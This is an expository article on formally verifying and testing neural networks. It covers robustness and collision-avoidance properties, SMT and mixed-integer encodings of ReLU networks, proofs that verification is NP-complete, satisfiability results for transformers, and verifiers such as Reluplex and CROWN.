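# Testing neural networks by running them instead of encoding them as formulas

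## Two ways to check a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many numbers, which a computer adjusts using examples. Engineers use neural networks to label images, steer vehicles and produce text. Before relying on one, they can check in two ways whether some input could make it fail. They can translate the network into mathematical constraints and reason about every input of interest at once, or they can run it on chosen inputs and examine the outputs. Reasoning about the constraints can prove that none of those inputs causes a failure, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Running the network takes little more computation than ordinary use and works at any size, but each run tests only one input.

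### What a network computes

A feed-forward network, the simplest kind of neural network, is a stack of layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the layer's input, which is a list of numbers, then adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function to the result. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes a layer as f(Ax + b), where x is the input list, A the table of weights, b the list of biases and f the activation function. The output of one layer is the input of the next. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which training adjusts.

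A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, written ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Without a nonlinear function like this between the layers, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum.

Bollig gives a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of three ReLU neurons, and one output:

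output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always combine to x₂, whatever its sign. If x₁ is the larger input, the remaining term adds the difference and the output is x₁; if not, that term is zero and the output is x₂. So the network computes the larger of its two inputs. Bollig then keeps the structure and changes the weights:

output = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

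It is much harder to see what this version computes. The inputs 3 and 2 give 3.049, and 4 and 9 give 9.026, so it seems to return a number slightly above the larger input. Networks in practical use have many more of the same parts, and nobody can tell how they behave just by reading them.

### What a property is

To check a network, someone has to state what it should do, and for most tasks nobody can state that in full. A classifier of animal pictures, for example, should recognise a dog as a dog, but Bollig remarks that anyone who could define mathematically which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. Engineers can instead write down a partial requirement, called a property, of the form "for every input in this set, the output satisfies this condition". For the altered network above, one property would be that for every pair of inputs between 0 and 100, the output is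 at least as large as both.

For image classifiers, the standard property to check is local robustness. A classifier computes one score per label and picks the label with the highest score. Tiny changes to an image, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can change which label scores highest. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the verifier of the same name, calls a network δ-locally-robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to x and to every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ. Here ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change in any single input value, so no pixel value may change by more than δ. Equivalently, no other label may score higher than the original label anywhere in that neighbourhood.

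Even a narrow neighbourhood holds a great many images. In *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, Pei, Wang and colleagues consider a 28-by-28 picture of a handwritten digit whose pixels may each shift by one grey level, and put the number of variants at up to 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. Local robustness concerns only one picture and its surroundings, and it does not require the label to be right. A network that labels a picture of a dog as a cat, and keeps that label under every small change, is locally robust at that picture.

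Aviation provides a property with more direct consequences. ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of systems that recommend manoeuvres when another aircraft comes too close, and ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu. Seven quantities define an encounter: the distance to the intruder, the angle at which it appears, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

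The designers computed a score for each advisory in millions of discrete situations and stored the scores in a table. The full table takes hundreds of gigabytes. A thinned version still takes over 2 GB, too much for certified avionics, so Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4 MB network to reproduce it. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the decision logic as a set of large lookup tables, and neural networks as one proposed way to shrink them.

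Katz and colleagues took a later prototype that splits the work among 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network has the remaining five quantities as inputs, five scores as outputs, and 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. In these networks the lowest score marks the best action. One of the rules that Katz and colleagues wrote down covers an intruder straight ahead and approaching:

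- the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead;
- its heading is almost exactly opposite, at 3.10 radians or more;
- the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960.

For every input in that set, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Few would dispute this, because at those speeds the two aircraft close the whole gap in less than a second. The rule is hard to check because it covers a continuous range of distances, angles and speeds.

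### What evidence settles the question

In the altered network from Bollig's notes, both runs quoted above satisfy the requirement that the output be at least as large as each input. But the inputs 4 and 93 give 92.79, which is less than 93. This one run is enough to show that the property is false for inputs from 0 to 100, even though the other two runs satisfied it. The pair (4, 93) is a counterexample, an input in the set whose output breaks the property.

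When both inputs are between 0 and 9, no counterexample exists, but running the network cannot prove this because the range contains infinitely many pairs. Algebra can prove it with two cases. When x₂ is the larger input, the third ReLU is zero and the output exceeds x₂ by exactly 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂. When x₁ is the larger input, the output exceeds x₁ by at least 0.07 − 0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂. Neither expression drops below 0.0016 within the range, so the property holds for every pair. This proof uses the weights and a split into cases according to which ReLUs are active, without evaluating the network on any test input.

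Verification means proving that a property holds for every input in a given set, or finding a counterexample. Falsification only searches for a counterexample, without trying to prove that none exists. A single run can show that an input fails, but showing that no input fails requires an argument that covers the whole set. Testing can therefore only falsify such universal properties, as Sifakis (2023) states in *Testing System Intelligence*. Earlier certification work on aircraft collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient to show that networks with continuous inputs contain no faulty behaviour.

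Running a network amounts to a proof only when the set of inputs is finite and small enough for a tester to run the network on every member. Pei and colleagues built a tool, VeriVis, on this idea. Rotation angles vary continuously, but pixel values and coordinates are whole numbers, so only finitely many distinct rotated images exist. For an image of n pixels, at most n³ angles are enough to produce them all. VeriVis can therefore prove that every rotation of a given picture within five degrees receives the same label.

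The difference in evidence also shapes how researchers judge verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the field's annual contest. Each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores nothing. The organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand, so when tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. To allow for rounding, a tool still earns its points if the output breaks the property only to within a tolerance of 0.0001, but such an input cannot overturn another tool's report of a proof.

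A reported proof has no equally easy check, so confidence in it depends on the tool. Researchers therefore ask whether a verifier is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved. SobolBox, a small entrant in the 2026 contest, samples a network's outputs, uses optimisation to search for their extremes, and reports that the property holds if no output in the resulting range would violate it. The true range may be wider than the one it finds, so the tool's developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

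A verifier is complete if it always reaches an answer when given enough time. Many sound verifiers are incomplete. They compute an outer limit on what the network can produce, and if that limit is too loose, they cannot prove some true properties. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, calls this outcome a "don't know" state. Definitions of completeness vary, however, and completeness alone does not make a verifier's answers reliable. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. They point out that a search for counterexamples is then complete if it answers "true" whenever it finds none. Such a search would also answer "true" for every false property whose counterexamples it missed.

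Papers in this area also use the labels SAT and UNSAT, which can seem backwards at first because the solver searches for an input that breaks the property. SAT, for "satisfiable", means that such an input exists, so the property is false. UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds.

### Seeing inside a model and encoding it

How much of the model a tester can see is separate from what the tester does with it, but discussions of testing often conflate the two.

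Black-box and white-box testing both run the model. A black-box tester sees only the model's outputs, while a white-box tester can also read its weights, its activations (the values that neurons pass to the next layer) or its gradients (the rates at which an output changes as each input changes). Neither method uses a symbolic encoding, which translates the network and the property being checked into variables and constraints that a solver or bounding algorithm can analyze.

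A method can use a network's weights without reasoning about the network formally. The two are easily confused because encoding a network as a formula also requires its weights. Reluplex, for example, is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, and it builds those constraints from the network's weights and biases. DeepXplore, another tool from Pei and colleagues, uses gradients to find the change to an input that most increases the activation of a chosen neuron. It adjusts that change until it corresponds to something realistic, such as brightening every pixel equally, and then runs the network on the new image. Although DeepXplore relies on the network's internals, its results cover only the inputs it has run.

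The sources use these terms differently. Pei and colleagues rightly call VeriVis a black-box verification tool, since it proves properties by checking every case in a finite set. Sifakis reserves "white-box testing" for cases where the tester has a model of the system to reason about, and concludes that only black-box testing currently applies to neural networks. Under the definitions used here, however, DeepXplore is white-box testing. Sifakis also holds that reasoning cannot currently validate neural networks at all. That is too strong for small networks, because Reluplex reasons about the kind of model he has in mind.

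The two kinds of access and two kinds of treatment combine in only three ways, because a tester who cannot see the weights cannot write the constraints. The tester could train a substitute network on the observed outputs and encode that, but any proof would then be about the substitute.

| Regime | What the tester needs | What happens to the model | What it can deliver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
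| Black-box testing | Inputs and outputs | It runs on chosen inputs | Counterexamples; a proof only if the runs exhaust a finite set | SobolBox, in the contest that Ladner and colleagues describe |
| White-box testing | Gradients, activations or weights as well | It runs on inputs chosen with the help of internal readings | Counterexamples; a proof only if the runs exhaust a finite set | DeepXplore, from Pei and colleagues |
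| Symbolic encoding | The structure and all the weights | It becomes constraints over a whole set of inputs | Counterexamples or proofs | Reluplex, from Katz and colleagues |

One program can use both methods. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 contest, first uses gradients to search for a counterexample. It computes bounds on the outputs and attempts a proof only if the search finds none.

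A network's size can determine whether encoding it is practical. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and the largest network in the 2026 contest, an image classifier, has 138 million. The contest also includes vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, but the proposers cut these down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because such networks are hard to verify. Large language models have billions of parameters. If a solver can't finish, it gives no answer, even if it is sound, but anyone who can use a model can still run it on a test input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) explained that testing takes little enough computation to use on state-of-the-art networks, but doesn't provide provable guarantees. Many commercial models are available only through an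 interface that returns outputs, so outside testers can do only black-box testing.

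## How a network becomes a formula, and why solving it is expensive

Anyone who has a network's weights can write its computation as a list of equations and inequalities, with one variable for each quantity it computes. To check a property, they add its negation to the list, so that any solution a solver finds contains a counterexample. The list is easy to write even for a large network, but each ReLU can leave the solver with two cases, so the number of combinations to consider can double with each ReLU.

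### Two neurons, worked in full

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is small enough to solve by hand. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let the network compute

a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

For every input in the range, property P1 requires y ≤ 2.5 and property P2 requires y ≤ 1.9. The largest possible output is 2, so P1 is true and P2 is false, but a solver has to derive this from the constraints.

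An SMT solver accepts constraints that contain "and" and "or". Write h₁ and h₂ for the outputs of the two ReLUs. A counterexample to P1 is then a choice of x₁, x₂, a, b, h₁, h₂ and y that satisfies all of the following:

- −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂
- either a ≥ 0 and h₁ = a, or a ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0
- either b ≥ 0 and h₂ = b, or b ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0
- y = h₁ + h₂
- y > 2.5

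Katz and colleagues wrote each ReLU as a single if-then-else in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for SMT solvers. For the first neuron here, it would read `(assert (= h1 (ite (>= a 0) a 0)))`, meaning that h₁ equals a if a is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Verifiers once had their own formats for networks and properties. From 2020, VNN-LIB, a common format based on SMT-LIB, replaced them, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026).

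Every constraint above except the two either/or lines is linear, meaning it contains only sums of variables multiplied by constants. Solving a problem with only linear constraints is called linear programming, and computers do it quickly even with many variables. The either/or lines make the problem harder. Once the solver picks a case for each ReLU, only linear constraints remain, but two ReLUs give four combinations to try.

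| Case | Inputs it covers | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | x₁ ≥ \|x₂\| | 2x₁ | 2 |
| a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 | x₂ ≥ \|x₁\| | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| a ≤ 0, b ≥ 0 | −x₂ ≥ \|x₁\| | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| a ≤ 0, b ≤ 0 | −x₁ ≥ \|x₂\| | 0 | 0 |

Together, the four cases cover every input, and none of them allows an output above 2. The constraints for P1 therefore have no solution, so the solver reports UNSAT and P1 holds.

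For P2, only the last constraint changes, to y > 1.9. A solver that begins with the top row finds x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which gives y = 2. This refutes P2, so the solver can stop after one case, whereas proving P1 took all four. A tester could also have refuted P2 by trying random inputs, because about 2.6% of the input square violates it.

### Replacing "or" with whole numbers

Solvers for mixed-integer programming offer another way to write the same problem. They accept only linear constraints, but they can require some variables to be whole numbers. A variable that must be 0 or 1 can then take the place of the word "or". Since a always lies between −2 and 2, the first neuron becomes

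- h₁ ≥ a
- h₁ ≥ 0
- h₁ ≤ a + 2(1 − z₁)
- h₁ ≤ 2z₁
- z₁ is 0 or 1

If z₁ = 1, the third line becomes h₁ ≤ a. Together with the first line, this forces h₁ = a, and the second line then requires a ≥ 0. If z₁ = 0, the fourth line becomes h₁ ≤ 0, so h₁ is 0 and a cannot be positive. In both cases the remaining line has no effect, because a is always between −2 and 2. The second neuron needs the same lines with b, h₂ and z₂.

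The constant 2 comes from the range of a. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) gives the general form. For a neuron whose input lies between l and u, the last two inequalities become h ≤ a − l(1 − z) and h ≤ uz. Any correct limits give a correct encoding, and Katz and colleagues used one very large constant for every neuron when they tried a mixed-integer solver. But loose limits make the problem much slower to solve, and the two-neuron network illustrates why.

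A mixed-integer solver usually starts by dropping the whole-number requirement, so that z₁ and z₂ may take any value between 0 and 1. This leaves a linear program whose largest y is 3, which is too high to prove P1. (With 100 in place of 2, it would have been 101.) The solver then splits on z₁. With z₁ = 0, the largest y is 2, which settles both signs of b together. With z₁ = 1, it is still 3, so the solver splits again on z₂, and the largest y is 2 in both halves. The solver therefore needs three final cases instead of four. In larger problems the saving can be enormous, depending on how tight the limits are.

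The method covers more than plain ReLU layers. Tjeng and colleagues point out that convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are linear. They encode a maximum with one 0-or-1 variable for each value that could be the largest. Sigmoid and softmax functions are curved, so no finite list of linear cases describes them exactly.

The property is usually the shorter part of the encoding. For local robustness, two inequalities per pixel keep the changed image close to the original, and one more condition requires some other label to score higher than the original one. A property that compares two inputs needs two copies of the network. Katz and colleagues used two copies to check whether any two nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space, could receive very different scores. They could rule this out only for small networks, because the second copy doubles the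 number of ReLUs and the inputs are no longer confined to one small neighbourhood.

### How the cases multiply

Each ReLU neuron adds two real variables to the encoding, for its value before and after activation, and one equation for the weighted sum. The SMT version also adds one either/or choice, while the mixed-integer version adds one 0-or-1 variable and four inequalities. An ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs needs about 600 real variables, 300 zero-or-one variables, 300 equations and 1,200 inequalities in the mixed-integer version, plus a few lines for the inputs, the outputs and the property. Each equation has one term per incoming weight, so the encoding's length grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

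The number of cases grows much faster, because each additional ReLU can double it. With 300 ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to go through one at a time.

Not every ReLU needs two cases. If x₁ in the example is limited to values between 0.5 and 1, and x₂ to values between −0.5 and 0.5, then a and b both stay between 0 and 1.5, so neither ReLU switches off and y is always 2x₁. A neuron is stable if its input keeps the same sign over the whole input set, and Tjeng and colleagues give such neurons no 0-or-1 variable. Only unstable neurons, whose input can have either sign, need two cases, so k of them give up to 2ᵏ combinations.

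Many of those combinations may be impossible. In a network with two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches along a straight line across the input plane, so ten neurons divide the plane into at most 56 regions, far fewer than the 1,024 combinations of ten binary choices. With ten or more inputs, all 1,024 can occur. A solver also has to do some work to rule out impossible combinations.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

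No known method avoids this growth for every network, and complexity theory gives a strong reason to doubt that one exists. Complexity theorists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for any NP-complete problem, although nobody has proved it.

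In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues argued that the search for counterexamples in ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their argument starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that was already known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT problem consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, illustrate the construction with this formula:

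(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

The matching network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Negation is the linear function 1 − x. A clause whose three parts have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 1 if at least one part is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The ReLU keeps the result at exactly 1 when two or three parts are true. The network's output is the sum of the clause values, so it reaches 3 only when all three clauses are true. If X₁ and X₂ are true and the other variables false, the output is 3. If X₀ and X₂ are true and the others false, the second clause fails and the output is 2. Asking whether the network can ever output 3 is therefore the same as asking whether the formula has a solution. The construction works for any 3-SAT problem and the network is not much longer than the formula,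 so an efficient way to find counterexamples would also solve 3-SAT efficiently.

The inputs of a network are real numbers, however, and a tester could also enter 0.5. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such values with an extra piece of network for each input. For a very small number ε, it computes

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

and they required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They stated that only inputs close to 0 or close to 1 would pass. But if ε is 0.01 and x is 0.5, both terms are zero and the input passes. Sälzer and Lange showed that in fact every x between 0 and 1 does. This breaks the argument completely. If every input is 0.5, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, every clause has the value 1, and the network reports a solution even for formulas that have none.

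Their replacement is ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½. The two ReLUs add up to the distance between x and ½, so the expression is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Requiring it to be zero for every input repairs the proof. According to Sälzer and Lange, Katz and colleagues repaired this step differently in a 2021 journal version of their paper.

The other half of the proof must show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample as the certificate, since anyone can check it by running the network. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, objected that a real number may need infinitely many digits, so a short certificate might not exist. Their certificate instead lists the case of each ReLU, like the name of one row in the table for the two-neuron network. With the cases fixed, only a linear program remains, which a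 computer can solve in polynomial time. It also follows that whenever a counterexample exists, one can be written with reasonably few digits, so the original certificate works after all.

This version of the proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs and linear neurons the network has.

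Restricting the network in other ways doesn't help much. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is just as hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. In their construction, each of the n variables adds |x − ½| to the output. This term is at most ½, and it reaches ½ only when x is 0 or 1. Each false clause reduces the output, so the output can equal n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. For the formula above, this takes a network of just 11 ReLUs, and the question is whether its output can be 2. They also showed that the problem remains hard when the weights and biases can take only three values, which are zero, one positive number and one negative number. Almost any class of networks used in practice contains examples like these.

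### What hardness means for a given network

If P ≠ NP, as is usually believed, no algorithm can settle every property of every ReLU network in polynomial time. NP-completeness describes the whole class of problems, though, and doesn't determine how long any one of them takes. The proof uses networks built to encode logic puzzles, which differ from the networks that training produces. A property that concerns only a small set of inputs may also leave few neurons unstable. Results on trained networks vary. Tjeng and colleagues checked an image classifier trained to resist small changes to its input, and the solver did not have to explore any cases for at least half of the test images. But some of Katz and colleagues' searches on 300-ReLU networks ran out of time.

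Complexity theory also explains why a reported proof of safety is harder to check than a counterexample. The problem of confirming that no counterexample exists is in a class called co-NP, and it has no known form of proof that is always short. The proof a program finds may therefore be very long.

The problem is hard whether or not the network is written as a formula. A testing method that always found a counterexample when one existed would also solve 3-SAT. Suppose a 3-SAT formula has 100 variables and only one assignment makes it true. A tester who tried random combinations of 0 and 1 on the corresponding network would have one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of success on each run. Testing is fast because it doesn't guarantee finding a counterexample. Incomplete verifiers likewise save time by not guaranteeing an answer.

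### Transformers and inputs of any length

An image classifier has a fixed number of inputs, but transformers, the networks behind large language models, read sequences of varying length. A question such as "can any text make this model give this output?" covers texts of every length. Longer texts need more variables, so no single finite list of constraints of the kind above covers them all.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied this question for encoders, which in their definition read a sequence and return one number. An encoder is satisfiable if at least one sequence makes it return 1. They proved that satisfiability is undecidable for some encoders, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for all of them, even with unlimited time. Their result applies to encoders with these features:

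- Each position in the sequence collects information only from the positions with the highest attention score, and averages over them if several tie (hardmax attention).
- A small ReLU network helps to compute the scores.
- Each position i receives both its own number and the sum of all numbers up to i.
- The arithmetic is exact, or its precision grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The player has a set of tiles, with rules for which tiles may be horizontal or vertical neighbours, and must lay them in rows of one, two, three and more tiles. The puzzle fixes the first and last tiles, but the player chooses the number of rows. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a correct tiling exists. For any such puzzle, Sälzer and colleagues build a four-layer encoder that reads the tiles row by row as one sequence. Two layers calculate the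 row and column of each tile, one compares neighbours, and the last combines the results. The encoder returns 1 only for a correct tiling, so an algorithm for satisfiability would also decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

A tester who ran such an encoder on every sequence, shortest first, would eventually find one that it accepts, if any exists. Otherwise the search would never end, and the tester could never conclude from it that the encoder is safe.

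Two restrictions make the problem decidable. One is a maximum length, n, for the sequence, which lets an algorithm try every possible sequence. The problem is still NP-complete if n itself counts toward the problem's size. If only the number of digits in n counts, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, a class whose certificates can be exponentially long. Mathematicians have proved that the hardest problems in NEXPTIME have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the difficulty here doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

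The other restriction is fixed-width arithmetic, in which every number has the same limited number of bits. An encoder can then distinguish only a limited number of situations. Sälzer and colleagues showed that if the information about positions also repeats, one can cut stretches out of a very long sequence without changing the result. So an encoder that accepts any sequence at all accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size. The result holds for hardmax attention and for softmax, the smooth kind that practical models use. The problem is still decidable with other ways of marking positions, but it is at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME.

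*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) gives less encouraging results for transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other position. Attention in these transformers can be restricted to earlier or later positions, which is not possible in the encoders of Sälzer and colleagues. Even at fixed precision, the shortest sequence that such a transformer of size N accepts can have a doubly exponential length, on the order of 2 to the power 2ᴺ. For N = 10, that number has 309 digits. Deciding whether the transformer accepts any sequence at all is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

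Sälzer and colleagues had left open whether unrestricted softmax transformers are undecidable too. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), a paper on whether a model can reveal certain information, cites a proof from the same year that they are undecidable with two layers and no position information, and says that the one-layer case remains open. The paper itself considers inputs of limited length and finite arithmetic. Under these limits, proving that a small two-layer transformer never gives a particular output is co-NP-complete.

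Transformers share this difficulty with state space models, which read a sequence one element at a time and update an internal state as they go. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that satisfiability is undecidable for state space models in general, but decidable under two restrictions drawn from practice.

Deployed models have fixed-width numbers and a maximum input length, so the undecidability results do not apply to them directly. In principle a computer could try every permitted input, but as with ReLU networks, there are too many to try in practice.

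### From Reluplex to its successors

Before 2017, tools for verifying neural networks could handle about 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex raised this to 300. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming that starts with a trial value for every variable and repeatedly corrects values that break a constraint. Katz and colleagues gave each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and allowed their values to temporarily violate the ReLU function during the search.

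The Reluplex paper demonstrates this on a network with one input and two ReLUs. One ReLU receives the input, the other receives its negative, and the network's output is their sum. The task is to find an input between 0 and 1 whose output lies between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. This forces the first ReLU's output up to 0.5 while its input is still 0, but a ReLU with input 0 must output 0. So the program raises that input to 0.5 as well, which makes the network's input 0.5 and the second ReLU's input −0.5. All constraints now hold, and the program has not had to split any ReLU into cases. In the experiments, it split a ReLU only after five failed repairs. Each split also narrowed the range of other variables, and splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

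General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on eight simple problems, all with solutions, about two ACAS Xu networks. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none within four hours, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, solved three in about a second each but ran out of time whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

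Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Four of them show the range of results:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 hours for the proofs | 1,522,384 |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" is never the best advisory | 42 | All proved | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
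| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | | |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network repeats it or gives "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours | 116,697 |

The proofs for the head-on encounter took about 1,240 splits per network, compared with 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. The property that timed out covers almost every distance, angle and speed, so it probably left many more neurons unstable. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original lookup table that simulations had already revealed without any encoding.

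Solving time depended heavily on how much of the input space a property covered. At one test point, proving that the advisory stayed the same took 6 seconds when each input could change by 0.01, and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, when each could change by 0.1. Reluplex used ordinary rounded arithmetic to save time, and its developers acknowledged that this prevented them from guaranteeing soundness.

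Tjeng and colleagues reported later in 2017 that their mixed-integer verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that alters a classifier's answer. It also handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. Each case still took as much work to solve, but the verifier first showed that most of the neurons were stable, leaving fewer cases to check. It computed rough limits for each neuron, then tighter ones only where the rough limits did not determine the sign. It also discarded any label that could not get the highest score.

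One experiment shows how much this preparation mattered. Tjeng and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had also been trained to resist small changes. When they computed the limits only for images near the one in question, the solver explored an average of 1.9 cases per image, and the total time averaged 3.5 seconds. When they computed the limits for all possible images, the averages rose to 650 cases and 58 seconds. For one such classifier, they could settle every image in the test set, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found a counterexample for 4.38% of the images and proved that none existed for the rest. Incomplete verifiers could already prove some images safe but left others undecided.

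Newer verifiers have replaced both programs, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe the main ones. α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification contest from 2021 to 2024, runs on graphics processors and computes limits on the outputs directly from the layers, without solving a linear program for each case. When the limits are too loose, it splits ReLUs as the older programs did, but it can process thousands of cases at once. Marabou 2.0 measures how much a trial solution violates the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce that amount to zero. NeuralSAT records impossible combinations of ReLU cases as it finds them and skips every later case that contains them. All complete verifiers of this kind can still take exponential time.

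## Bounding all outputs at once, and how far verification now scales

A verifier can first use bound propagation to compute limits that contain every output the network can produce on the input set, instead of going through the network's ReLU cases one by one. If the limits satisfy the property, the property is proved. If they are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases and computes limits for each. The best verifiers of 2026 combine these two steps. They can prove properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but they often fail on transformers about 2,000 times smaller.

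### From intervals to straight lines

The two-neuron network from the previous section has inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and computes

a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

Property P1 requires y ≤ 2.5, and the largest possible output is 2. The simplest form of bound propagation gives each quantity an interval:

- a and b each lie between −2 and 2.
- ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) therefore each lie between 0 and 2.
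- y is their sum, so it lies between 0 and 4.

All of this is true, but a limit of 4 does not prove P1. The output could reach 4 only if a and b were both 2, which would require x₂ to be both 1 and −1. Intervals record the range of each neuron but not how the neurons depend on each other. Vorobyov and Ilyushin show this with the same two sums and no ReLUs. The sum a + b equals 2x₁, so it stays between −2 and 2, but adding the two intervals gives −4 to 4. The error grows with depth. Ten such layers would multiply each input by 32, while the intervals would widen to ±1,024.

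CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps the connection by putting a straight line above each ReLU and another below it. For a neuron whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, this becomes ReLU(a) ≤ a/2 + 1, and the same holds for b. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

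CROWN cancels the two opposite uses of x₂, which interval arithmetic cannot do. The mixed-integer solver in the previous section also started with a limit of 3, but it had to solve a linear program to get it, whereas CROWN needs only substitution. A limit of 3 is not low enough for P1.

In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the ReLU's coefficient, then substitutes the weighted sum from the layer before, and continues until only the inputs remain. The largest value of the resulting linear function on a box of inputs is easy to find, because it occurs when each input is at one end of its range. Drawing the lines requires l and u for every neuron, so the verifier must first bound the earlier layers, either in the same way or with intervals. According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with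 Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. A verifier can thus compute loose bounds that cover infinitely many inputs in roughly the time of a few ordinary runs.

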